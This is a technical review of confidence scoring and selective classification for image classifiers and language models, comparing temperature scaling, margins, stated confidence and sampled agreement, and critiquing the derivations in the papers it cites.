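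| Score | AUROC, mistakes | AUROC, unknown classes | Mistakes accepted | Unknown classes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC | 0.904 | 0.926 | 52.1% | 35.0% |

The energy score and ViM, both designed to detect unknown classes, are slightly better than the MSP at that task but much worse at catching ordinary mistakes. SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis propose, improves on the MSP for unknown classes without losing anything on mistakes. It combines the MSP with a second score S₂:

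SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

In the version shown here, S₂ measures how well the network's internal features fit the main patterns in the training data. The constant a is three standard deviations below the average S₂ of known inputs, and b is 1 divided by that standard deviation.

For an input with an average S₂, the second factor is 1.05, so the MSP almost entirely determines the score. If S₂ is three standard deviations below average, an MSP of 0.95 gives the same score as an MSP of about 0.90 with an average S₂. At five standard deviations below, the equivalent MSP is 0.60. S₂ can considerably lower the ranking of an unusual input but makes little difference among normal ones.

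This design limits the damage when S₂ is misleading. On colonoscopy images, S₂ alone did worse than chance. ViM, which adds S₂ to the energy score, accepted 44.6% of them, while SIRC accepted 27.3%, close to the MSP's 26.5%. On random noise, where S₂ worked well, SIRC accepted 11.0%, compared with 56.8% for the MSP.

The best choice depends on how common unknown classes are and how harmful errors on them are. The MSP was best when ordinary mistakes made up most of the losses. SIRC also needs the network's internal features, so someone who has saved only the logits can't use it.

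### Margins when everything is mixed together

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, tested confidence scores on mixtures of ordinary images, corrupted images and images from unknown classes. They object to softmax scores mainly because rescaling the logits, as temperature scaling does, can change the ranking. In a four-class example, multiplying the logits of the best possible linear classifier by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4 gave the MSP a different risk-coverage curve each time. They argue that there is no natural choice of scale, so comparisons between softmax scores are unreliable.

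They recommend two scores that keep the same order at any scale. One is the logit margin. The other, the geometric margin, first divides each class's logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the last layer:

d_k = z_k / ‖w_k‖

The score is the largest d_k minus the second largest, where d_k is the signed distance from the input's features to the plane where the logit of class k is zero. The class with the largest d_k is not always the predicted class, because the weight vectors can have different lengths.

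In the four-class example, the margin rejected points near the boundaries between classes, while the MSP rejected points near the centre, where all four classes meet. Small random movements of the points caused errors mostly near the boundaries, so the margin still did better. Much larger movements thoroughly mixed the classes, and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage.

The next table shows the results for EVA, an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy. The last two columns give the selective risk averaged over coverages up to 10%, where the system answers only its most confident cases.

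| Test images | AURC, logit margin | AURC, MSP | Up to 10% coverage, logit margin | Up to 10% coverage, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet and corrupted images | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| ImageNet and unknown classes | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.131 |
| All three | 0.054 | 0.066 | 0.003 | 0.052 |

The geometric margin gave nearly the same AURCs as the logit margin. Unknown classes hardly affect the last row, because they make up less than 2% of that mixture.

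Across all coverages, the margin improves AURC by about 0.01 whether or not the data have changed. EVA's MSP was already poor on ordinary images, so most of this gain looks like a repair that carries over to new data, as in the ImageNetV2 results, rather than special resistance to change. Unknown classes are a partial exception, because among the most confident answers they raise the average error rate from 3.2% to 13.1% with the MSP but only from 0.2% to 1.0% with the margin.

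Liang and colleagues compared the margins with the MSP at its original scale, not with the MSP after fitting a temperature to AURC. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the MSP with a fitted temperature did almost exactly as well as the margin, so some of the margins' advantage might disappear in a fairer comparison.

The margins also gave no clear gain on two other tasks. For photos of animals taken by automatic cameras, some at new locations, AURC was 0.100 with the logit margin and 0.101 with the MSP. At coverages up to 10%, the margin was slightly worse, with an average error rate of 1.8% against 1.4% for the MSP. For Amazon reviews, some by new users, AURC was 0.142 with the margin and 0.140 with the MSP.

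## Applying the same corrections to language models

A language model, unlike an image classifier, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so anyone who wants it to abstain must first choose how to measure its confidence. That choice determines whether a fitted temperature can change the ranking of answers by confidence or only rescale their scores.

### Where the confidence comes from

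When a language model chooses among labelled options, its logits for the labels form a vector like a classifier's. A program takes the logits at the point where the answer letter comes next, keeps only those for the option labels, and applies the softmax. *Safety-Flag* uses two labels and *Beyond Outcome Rewards* uses up to ten. The method requires access to the token probabilities, which some companies withhold. *Safety-Flag* could get them for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not for its gpt-5.4-mini.

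The model can also state its confidence. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to answer, write down what could be wrong with the answer, and then give a number between 0 and 1. This works for any question, but models tend to reuse a few values, so many answers get the same score.

Agreement among sampled answers also gives a confidence score without token probabilities. Luo and colleagues generate eight responses to each question and use the share that match the first as the confidence in that answer. The model always chooses the most likely next token for the first response, then generates the other seven by picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, at a temperature of 0.7. This temperature also divides the logits, but it controls how varied the text is and isn't fitted to labelled examples.

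For free-text answers, Luo and colleagues also tried the average log-probability of the tokens in the response.

| Source of confidence | What it supplies | Can one temperature reorder the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, two options | Two logits | No |
| Token probabilities, three or more options | One logit per option | Yes |
| Stated confidence | One number | No |
| Average log-probability of the response | One number | No |
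| Agreement among samples | One share, or one for each distinct answer | Only if all the shares are kept |

As an example of the last row, eight samples may split 5–3 between two answers or 5–1–1–1 among four, and the agreement is 0.625 in both cases. Squaring each answer's share and dividing by the sum of the squares, which is temperature scaling with T = 0.5, raises the top answer's score to 0.74 for the first split and 0.89 for the second. None of the studies in this section tried this.

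### Why a single number behaves like two classes

A stated confidence of s can be read as a probability s that the answer is right and 1 − s that it is wrong. With only two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the confidences or breaks ties between them. With T = 2, for example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.75 and 0.67. MaxLogit-pNorm is even less useful here because it gives every two-class input the same score.

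Spreading the remaining probability over the other options doesn't help, because it adds no information about the question beyond the stated confidence. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* does this to compare stated confidence with full distributions, giving the chosen option the stated value and dividing the rest equally among the others. Among questions with the same number of options, changing the temperature still doesn't change the ranking, and MaxLogit-pNorm still gives every question the same score.

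### Stated confidence on medical questions

Luo and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after training it in three ways on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The first method, RLVR, rewards only correct answers. The second, RLCR, also subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence from the reward. The third, RLSR, is their own method for lowering AURC. It ranks a batch of 1,536 responses by stated confidence, then rewards each correct answer and penalizes each wrong one by the weight that an error at that rank has in AURC.

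They then applied the three versions to MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, on which each was right 57% to 59% of the time. The goal was to answer only questions on which the model would be at least 75% accurate. RLVR could not reach that on the 1,272 validation questions. Even with the confidence threshold at its maximum of 1, only 66.6% of its answers were right.

Fitting a temperature to RLVR's stated confidences gave T ≈ 47.9, which compressed values that had ranged from 0.5 to 1 into a range of about 0.50 to 0.62. The risk-coverage curve and the 66.6% figure did not change.

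The model was severely overconfident, but the size of its fitted temperature, 47.9, depends largely on how the calculation handled a confidence of exactly 1. Such a confidence stays at 1 at every temperature, so to get 0.62 the calculation must have replaced 1 with a slightly smaller number, apparently about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. If it had used 0.999 instead, a temperature of about 14 would have given the same 0.62.

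The two other versions did reach 75% on the validation questions, but at very low coverage. RLCR answered 18 of the 1,273 test questions (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%), while RLSR answered 38 (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%). With so few answers, RLSR's true error rate could be as high as 35% by the binomial limit used for setting thresholds, though Luo and colleagues present the result as a clear win for RLSR.

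Luo and colleagues scaled only the model's stated confidence, so their experiment also doesn't show that temperature scaling is useless on MedQA. With four options, the model's logits for the four letters would form a full vector, and applying a temperature to them could reorder the answers.

### Flagging harmful content

*Safety-Flag* asks models whether to flag a text as unsafe. It combines seven public datasets into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. It reads the probabilities of "flag" and "do not flag" from the model's logits, so these also form a two-class score.

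All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. The table compares the token probabilities with the models' stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 and with agreement among five sampled answers. The scaled figures are averages over 20 random splits, each with half of the items for fitting and half for testing.

| Model | ECE, token | ECE, token after scaling | ECE, stated | AURC, token | AURC, stated | AURC, agreement |
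|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.169 | 0.037 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

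Scaling reduced the ECE of the token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change the decisions or their ranking by confidence, so each model's token AURC stayed the same.

Before scaling, someone choosing by ECE would pick the stated confidence for every model, even though it always ranks errors worse than the token probabilities do. After scaling, the token probabilities are better on both measures for every model except OLMo-2-7B, whose stated confidence still has a slightly lower ECE. So if the token probabilities are available, it makes sense to use them and correct their scale.

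OLMo-2-7B needed the smallest correction, but its confidence scores are the worst at ranking wrong answers below correct ones. Its NAURC, calculated with the formula for a perfect order, is about 0.71, compared with 0.30 for Qwen2.5-32B. Sending the half of the items with the lowest confidence to a human would lower OLMo-2-7B's error rate only from 32% to 25%, while Qwen2.5-32B's would fall from 14% to 4%.

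A single temperature also can't correct a bias towards one answer. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of the harmless items and misses only 8% of the harmful ones. On this balanced set, its decisions to flag are right about 52% of the time and its decisions not to flag about 66% of the time. Temperature scaling treats both decisions alike, which probably helps explain why Llama's ECE is still the highest after scaling. A separate threshold for each decision, like those Fumera and colleagues used for farmland images, would let the system rely more on the "do not flag" decisions without changing any of them, but *Safety-Flag* doesn't test this.

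Changing the prompt can also change a model's errors. Rephrasing the instructions reduced Llama's false alarms on one of the seven datasets from 97% to 49%. On two of the three datasets tested, swapping the letters for the two options made Gemma-2-9B switch from mostly flagging too much to mostly flagging too little. A threshold or temperature fitted with one prompt therefore needs to be rechecked whenever the prompt changes, even if the model stays the same.

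### When agreement is worth its cost

Sampled agreement ranked errors worse than token probabilities did for every model in *Safety-Flag*, but it was the best confidence score in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. The next table shows the AURC results from those experiments on two versions of HotPotQA.

| Score | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
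| Average log-probability | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among eight responses | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In each row, Luo and colleagues trained RLCR and RLSR with the score shown, while RLVR is the same trained model throughout.

The two studies probably differ because sampling adds information beyond the logits only in Luo and colleagues' study. In *Safety-Flag*, the model gives its decision before any reasoning, so five samples only estimate a probability that the logits already give exactly. If that probability is 0.99, all five samples agree 95% of the time, and many items get the same confidence score. Luo and colleagues' models reason before answering, and each sample can follow a different line of reasoning, so agreement shows whether the answer depends on which line the model followed.

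For RLVR, changing the score from stated confidence to agreement lowered AURC from 0.56 to 0.37 without any retraining, a larger gain than RLSR's training achieved with stated confidence. When both use agreement as the score, RLSR's advantage over RLVR shrinks to 0.02. RLSR's training therefore mostly improved the stated confidence, which had been nearly useless in RLVR. RLVR's stated confidence averaged 1.00 on questions that all three versions got right and 0.98 on those that all three got wrong, while RLSR's averaged 0.89 and 0.52.

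Agreement is a post-hoc correction in that it leaves the weights alone, but it gathers new information from the model instead of applying a fixed formula to existing outputs. This takes eight responses per question. RLSR's stated confidence needs only one, which could justify the training in a heavily used system.

RLSR's better order came with worse calibration. With stated confidence on HotPotQA, its ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for RLCR.

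### Multiple-choice questions

With three or more options, temperature scaling can change how a model's answers rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot ran a preliminary test with Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but did not change the excess AURC. Averaging five copies of the model, each lightly fine-tuned separately, improved both. The single model was not fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of fine-tuning.

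They also report that excess AURC, the gap to a perfect order, fell from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU when they moved from the 4-billion-parameter model to one with 12 billion. But the larger model is also much more accurate, with 74.5% against 59.6% on MMLU. It is no better at ranking its errors when measured by NAURC, which adjusts for accuracy. NAURC is about 0.35 for both models on ARC-Challenge, and 0.35 for the smaller and 0.37 for the larger on MMLU.

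*Beyond Outcome Rewards* tests this in more detail on four models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, each model writes a short explanation and then gives a probability for every option. The study compares two kinds of training and applies temperature scaling to every trained version, fitting the temperature by likelihood on 300 questions. The comparison therefore shows any difference in ranking that remains after this kind of scaling.

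The standard training method, GRPO, rewards the model when a sampled answer is right. If u is the model's vector of probabilities and q the vector of true ones, the expected reward is

Σ_k u_k q_k

When one of two answers is right 70% of the time, giving it a probability of 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while giving it a probability of 1 earns 0.70. The reward favours certainty, even though the answer is wrong 30% of the time. The study's own method, PRDO, instead rewards

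2u_y − Σ_k u_k²

where y is the correct option. This is 1 minus the Brier score taken over all the options. It averages 0.58 for a probability of 0.7 and only 0.40 for a probability of 1, so the model does best by reporting the true chance.

Before scaling, two of the models trained with GRPO gave a confidence of at least 0.99 to 61% to 69% of their wrong answers on MMLU-Pro. With PRDO, the figure was about 1% or less. Scaling made GRPO's confidences less extreme but left most of their order unchanged. The table compares PRDO with GRPO after scaling both. The last column also compares PRDO with a simpler version that learned to give the right option without an explanation.

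| Model | Accuracy, PRDO minus GRPO | Coverage at 20% error, PRDO minus GRPO | Excess AURC, PRDO minus GRPO | Excess AURC, PRDO minus direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.6 points | +12.3 points | −0.122 | −0.016 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.6 points | +27.3 points | −0.132 | −0.023 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +4.0 points | +29.0 points | −0.103 | −0.012 |
| Phi-4-mini | +4.1 points | +38.2 points | −0.080 | −0.015 |

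PRDO improved the ranking of answers by confidence much more than scaling could, and it also produced slightly more correct answers. The last column suggests that most of the gain is not specific to PRDO, since training on direct answers gives more than four-fifths of the same improvement in excess AURC. Both methods reward accurate probabilities, so the main lesson may be that rewarding only correct answers damages the ranking. A control experiment supports this. When the squared term was removed from PRDO's reward, leaving a reward for correctness alone, AURC worsened by 0.10 to 0.14 in three of four tests.

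The improvement also appears when the threshold must come with an error bound. The search for a threshold that would keep the error rate below 20% used 1,000 separate questions and corrected for trying 19 thresholds. It succeeded in 10 of the 12 PRDO runs and none of the 12 GRPO runs.

A better order can come with more errors, though. In another task, the models judged whether a proposed answer to a maths problem was correct. PRDO lowered the AURC of Qwen3-0.6B by 0.093 but also lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points. The drop in accuracy was 2.0 points with five training runs instead of three, and 4.0 points on a similar set of problems. The larger Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear gain or loss on the first set. Since this task has only two options, changing the temperature could not have produced the better order.

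The study also shows that the exact temperature can matter little for ranking. It tested the trained Qwen models on new questions, first with the old temperature and then with a refitted one. Refitting changed PRDO's AURC advantage over GRPO by only 0.001 on ARC-Challenge and, as expected, not at all on yes-or-no questions. But this comparison would not detect a shift that affected PRDO and GRPO equally.

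These results are not a full test of fixed corrections on multiple-choice questions. Neither Rabanser and Papernot nor *Beyond Outcome Rewards* tested MaxLogit-pNorm or chose the temperature by AURC, which worked much better than choosing it by likelihood for the ImageNet classifiers that Cattelan and Silva repaired. These corrections may help less here, because four or ten options leave far fewer unlikely classes to suppress than 1,000 do, and because overconfident models need temperatures above 1, where Galil and colleagues mostly saw the ranking get worse. But the test needs only the saved option logits and a few hundred labelled questions, so it is worth running before trying repeated sampling or retraining.

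## What no fixed correction can change

Temperature scaling and normalised-logit scores change only the order in which a system rejects inputs as the confidence threshold rises. A classifier that gets 20% of its inputs wrong before the repair gets the same 20% wrong afterwards. With a better score, the system passes more of those inputs to whoever handles the rejected cases.

### The ceiling set by accuracy

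Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, derives the limit by counting. Suppose a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, and the system answers a share c. However good the score is, the correct answers can't make up more than a share a of all inputs, so the accuracy among the answers is at most

min(1, a/c)

| Coverage | Ceiling for an 80% accurate classifier | Ceiling for a 90% accurate classifier |
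|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 88.9% | 100% |
| 95% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

An application that needs 95% accuracy at 90% coverage therefore needs a classifier that is at least 85.5% accurate.

Even the best possible score usually falls short of this ceiling. Suppose the 80% accurate classifier is right 95% of the time on half of its inputs and 65% of the time on the other half, and nothing else about an input helps to predict an error. With the best possible score, the classifier answers the easier half first. Its accuracy is then 95% at 50% coverage, where the ceiling is 100%, and 81.7% at 90% coverage, where the ceiling is 88.9%.

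### Equal logits, equal confidence

A fixed correction has only the logits to work with. As *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) sets out, a typical classifier first turns the input into a list of internal features φ and then computes the logits as

z = Wφ + b

where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network turns 512 features into 10 logits. A linear map from 512 numbers to 10 leaves at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any logit.

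Two inputs that differ only in those directions get the same MSP, logit margin and normalised score, whatever the values of T and p. Suppose the classifier produces the same logits for a set of day photographs, on which it is right 95% of the time, and an equal number of night photographs, on which it is right 65% of the time. Any score computed from the logits gives them all the same value, so answering half of them gives 80% accuracy on average. A score that used the features might separate the day photographs from the night ones, and answering only the day photographs would give 95% accuracy.

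Exact ties like these are rare, but the limit applies generally. The best possible score from the logits is the probability that the prediction is correct given those logits, which averages over everything else that varies between inputs.

The argument is weaker for networks with many classes. If a network has 512 features and 1,000 classes, the logits usually determine the features completely, so they contain all the information in the features. But a formula with one fitted number can use very little of that information. The network may also have discarded useful information about the image before the last layer.

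### How much room is left after a repair

After the best correction, most of the ImageNet classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested with more than 80% accuracy had a NAURC between 0.15 and 0.17. EfficientNet-V2-XL had a NAURC of 0.169 after correction, which corresponds to an AURC of about 0.033. A perfect order would give an AURC of 0.011, so about two-thirds of the remaining AURC comes from an imperfect order.

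Very different networks have similar NAURC after repair, at 0.155 for EfficientNet-B7, 0.162 for ConvNeXt-Base and 0.167 for WideResNet50-2. One possible reason is that they are all tested on the same ambiguous images and doubtful labels, which no score can resolve. But they also share training data and a score formula, so the similarity doesn't show how much of the remaining NAURC no score could remove.

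### Five sources of the remaining gap

Rabanser and Papernot address that question with their five-term bound on the gap between the ceiling and the system's accuracy. They work with two classes. Let η be the true chance that an input belongs to class 1, and η_h the true chance that the classifier's prediction for it is right. The bound is the sum of these terms:

| Term | Definition | What could reduce it |
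|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over the accepted inputs | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| Model limits | Average absolute difference between η_h and η over the accepted inputs | A larger network, distillation |
| Ranking error | Average η_h over the best share c of inputs, minus its average over the accepted share c | A better score |
| Sampling noise | A constant times √(log(1/δ)/n), for n test examples and a chance δ that the bound fails | More labelled examples |
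| Remainder | Imperfect training, changes in the data, threshold errors and ties | Longer training, adaptation to new data, higher precision |

Label noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs. Threshold errors arise because a threshold chosen on m examples gives slightly different coverage on new ones. For coverage c, the difference is about √(c(1 − c)/m), or 1.3 percentage points at 80% coverage with 1,000 examples.

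An experiment by Rabanser and Papernot with the language model Gemma 3 4B suggests how much label noise can matter. They sorted the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. Excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random score has an excess AURC of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so NAURC on the noisiest quarter was at least 0.86, and the MSP was little better than chance there. However, sorting by agreement also picks out questions on which models are confidently wrong, so label noise may not be the only cause.

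### Where the derivation fails

The proof of the bound has several weak steps. The first is the claim that a classifier with accuracy a must be certain to be right on at least a share a of its inputs, which is true only without label noise. If every prediction has an 80% chance of being right, accuracy is 80% but no prediction is certain to be right. The bound is still correct, because Rabanser's counting argument doesn't need this claim.

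The proof has a more serious problem in its next step, which must bound the difference between the ceiling and the accuracy of the best order that can be chosen before the outcomes are known. The proof replaces that difference with the average of η_h minus the actual outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error. But η_h is the expected outcome, so this average is zero and can't bound a positive difference.

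The term for model limits doesn't measure what it should, either. η_h equals η whenever the classifier predicts class 1, so the term is zero for a classifier that always predicts class 1, however bad it is. If the classifier predicts class 0 for an input that is certain to be class 0, η_h is 1 and η is 0, so the term takes its largest possible value even though the prediction is correct.

The bound can be false, as in the case of a classifier that always answers class 1. A quarter of the inputs certainly belong to class 1, a quarter certainly belong to class 0, and half are equally likely to belong to either class. The classifier is right half of the time, so the ceiling at 50% coverage is 100%. If the accepted half consists of the two certain quarters, only half of the accepted answers are right, and the gap to the ceiling is 0.5.

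The terms for label noise and model limits are both zero here. The best half of the inputs consists of the certain class 1 inputs and half of the coin tosses. Its accuracy is 75%, so the ranking error is 0.25. The bound is therefore 0.25, only half the real gap.

Two changes make the bound valid. The first is to average label noise and model limits over the inputs that the best order would accept. The second is to define the term for model limits as max(η, 1 − η) − η_h, the accuracy lost by not using the best possible classifier. Noise and lost accuracy then add up to 1 − η_h, the chance of an error, for every input. In the example, the three terms are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which add up to the real gap of 0.5.

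In the corrected version, only the ranking error depends on the score, which also makes the limits of a repair clearer. Rabanser and Papernot are still right that a new score can't remove noise or make up for a weak classifier.

Their sampling term still needs care at low coverage because it depends on the total number of test examples rather than the number answered. At 1% coverage of 1,000 examples, the measured accuracy comes from only ten answers.

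### The comparison on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot also compared a fixed correction with self-adaptive training, which retrains the network with an extra class for abstaining, and with an ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks. Both methods need more computation than the correction. The comparison used a small convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Rabanser's thesis gives the results, averaged over five runs.

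| Network and measure | MSP | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, excess AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| CNN, ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18, excess AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18, ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50, excess AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50, ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

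Temperature scaling almost eliminated the CNN's calibration error but hardly changed its excess AURC. The ensembles lowered excess AURC by 16% to 24%, and self-adaptive training by 6% to 15%.

These gains are real for someone choosing a system, but some may come from better predictions, because excess AURC depends on accuracy and both methods change the predictions. If an ensemble raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 78% to 81% and its NAURC stayed the same, excess AURC would fall from 0.033 to 0.029, which is more than half of the improvement in the table. Cattelan and Silva cite several studies suggesting that ensembles are mostly just better classifiers, with no special advantage in estimating uncertainty.

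### Why the repairs on ImageNet were so much larger

Rabanser and Papernot conclude that temperature scaling barely helps selective classification, but Cattelan and Silva used it to cut EfficientNet-V2-XL's NAURC by more than half. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in how the networks were trained, how the temperature was chosen and which scores were tried.

Rabanser and Papernot trained their networks with ordinary cross-entropy loss and varied the images only with random crops and flips. They don't list label smoothing or mixup, the techniques most likely to have damaged the scores of some ImageNet classifiers, so their networks' scores probably needed much less repair.

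Standard temperature scaling fits T to likelihood. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, this gives only a little over a third of the gain from fitting T to AURC. On the two larger CIFAR-100 networks, even ECE changed little, which suggests that the fitted temperature was too close to 1 to change much in how predictions rank by confidence.

But the training recipe can't explain everything. Cattelan and Silva trained a VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with almost the same recipe: 200 epochs and the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule, crops and flips. MaxLogit-pNorm still gave the best risk-coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot tested no normalised-logit score, so their results don't show that every fixed correction would have failed on their networks. This would be easy to check from the saved logits.

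Their conclusion therefore holds for temperature scaling fitted to likelihood on conventionally trained networks. Their broader advice is to use methods that can change the order, but these can also make the order worse. Rabanser recommends vector scaling in the thesis as a way to close the gap, but advises against it in the paper with Papernot.

### Testing whether a better score is possible

Rabanser and Papernot test for remaining ranking error with a second model that predicts the classifier's mistakes. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the classifier's errors from its 512 features. The classifier's own estimate of its chance of being wrong is 1 − MSP. They define the advantage as the squared error of this estimate on test images minus the squared error of the small network's predictions.

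On CIFAR-10, the second model's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably over the plain MSP and temperature scaling, but not over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models, only the ensemble left little for the second model to improve. These results are changes since the first epoch, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the second model had no advantage.

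Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, give the test a theoretical basis. They prove that it is possible to build a second model that beats a classifier's own estimate of its loss if and only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some identifiable group of inputs. The day and night photographs are two such groups. The classifier's confidence may be right on average across both, but it is too low for one and too high for the other.

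Squared error can make a score's order look worse than it is, because it also penalizes a wrong scale. Suppose a score gives 0.6 to predictions that are right 90% of the time and 0.5 to predictions that are right 70% of the time. Its order is perfect, but a second model that outputs 0.9 and 0.7 has clearly lower squared error. Comparing the two by AURC or AUROC tests the order alone, as does calibrating the score with an increasing map before comparing squared errors.

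A small advantage doesn't rule out a large ranking error, either. If s is the confidence score, the best possible second model has an advantage equal to the average of (η_h − s)². The ranking error at coverage c is then at most

√(2 × advantage / c)

This is because the system's accepted inputs can differ from the ideal ones on at most a share 2c of all inputs, and ranking mistakes can occur only where s differs from η_h. Rabanser and Papernot give this bound without the c because their proof drops a division by c. The omission matters at low coverage. With an advantage of 0.001, the ranking error can be as large as 6 percentage points at 50% coverage and 14 points at 10% coverage.

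It makes sense to run the test twice:

1. Choose the best fixed score on the tuning set, as usual.
2. On separate labelled examples, train one small model to predict errors from the logits and another to predict them from the internal features.
3. Compare both with the fixed score by AURC on fresh examples, using a paired bootstrap to allow for chance.

If the model that uses only logits outperforms the fixed formula, the logits contain information that the formula doesn't use. If only the model with features outperforms it, the extra information is probably missing from the logits or hard to extract from them. If neither does, a better, more elaborate score may still exist, but there is less reason to search for one.

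### What to try next, and what it costs

| Method | What it needs | Cost of each prediction | Can the predicted class change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error predictor | Internal features and many labelled errors | Slightly higher | No |
| Disagreement between checkpoints | Copies of the network saved during training | One run per copy | No |
| Ensemble of five | Five trained networks | Five runs | Yes |
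| Retraining | The training data and a full training run | About the same | Yes |

An error predictor takes the least computation to use once trained, but it needs examples of errors to learn from. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes only about 500 errors on 10,000 held-out images, while a small network with 512 inputs can have tens of thousands of weights. Setting aside a fifth of the training data, as Rabanser and Papernot did, may also make the classifier less accurate.

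Giving a predictor more information doesn't always improve it. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) found that a small network predicted errors better from the softmax outputs than from the last layer's features. Adding Gogulapati's distance in feature space also made the combined score worse. Starting with the logits therefore makes sense, with features added only if they help on new data.

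Ensembles have a better record, but they multiply the computation needed for training and for every prediction. *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) tested whether networks trained on 266 ImageNet classes could recognize images from 266 other classes as unfamiliar. The two best methods were ensembles and MIMO, a single network that takes several images at once and predicts a label for each. To classify one image, MIMO takes several copies of it and averages the predictions. With enough capacity, it matched an ensemble. However, the paper mainly tested recognition of unknown classes, and the scores that work best for that can differ from those that work best for ranking errors.

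Saved checkpoints are another way to avoid training several networks. The method in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) saves copies of the network at different stages of training and measures how much their predictions disagree with the final network's. Rabanser compared it with other methods, using a ResNet-18 on small images of clothing (FashionMNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table shows excess AURC.

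| Method | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Self-adaptive training, scored by MSP | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| SelectiveNet, scored by MSP | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Disagreement between checkpoints | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Checkpoint disagreement did about as well as the ensemble on the first three datasets and needed only one training run. On traffic signs, where the MSP was already almost perfect, checkpoint disagreement did much worse. Someone who downloads a finished classifier usually can't use this method, because the checkpoints are rarely available.

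Retraining can also give the network a separate output for abstaining. *SelectiveNet* (2019) adds an output between 0 and 1, and the system answers when that output is above 0.5. Deep Gamblers instead adds a class for abstaining, as *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains. Self-adaptive training also adds such a class, and keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training example. According to *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), if this average gives the labelled class a low probability, the loss pushes the network towards abstaining on that example.

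An earlier paper on the method, *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), reports these error rates on CIFAR-10, taking the other methods' figures from their original papers:

| Coverage | Self-adaptive training | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05% | 6.12% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 3.37% | 3.49% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 90% | 1.93% | 2.19% | 2.43% | 2.89% |

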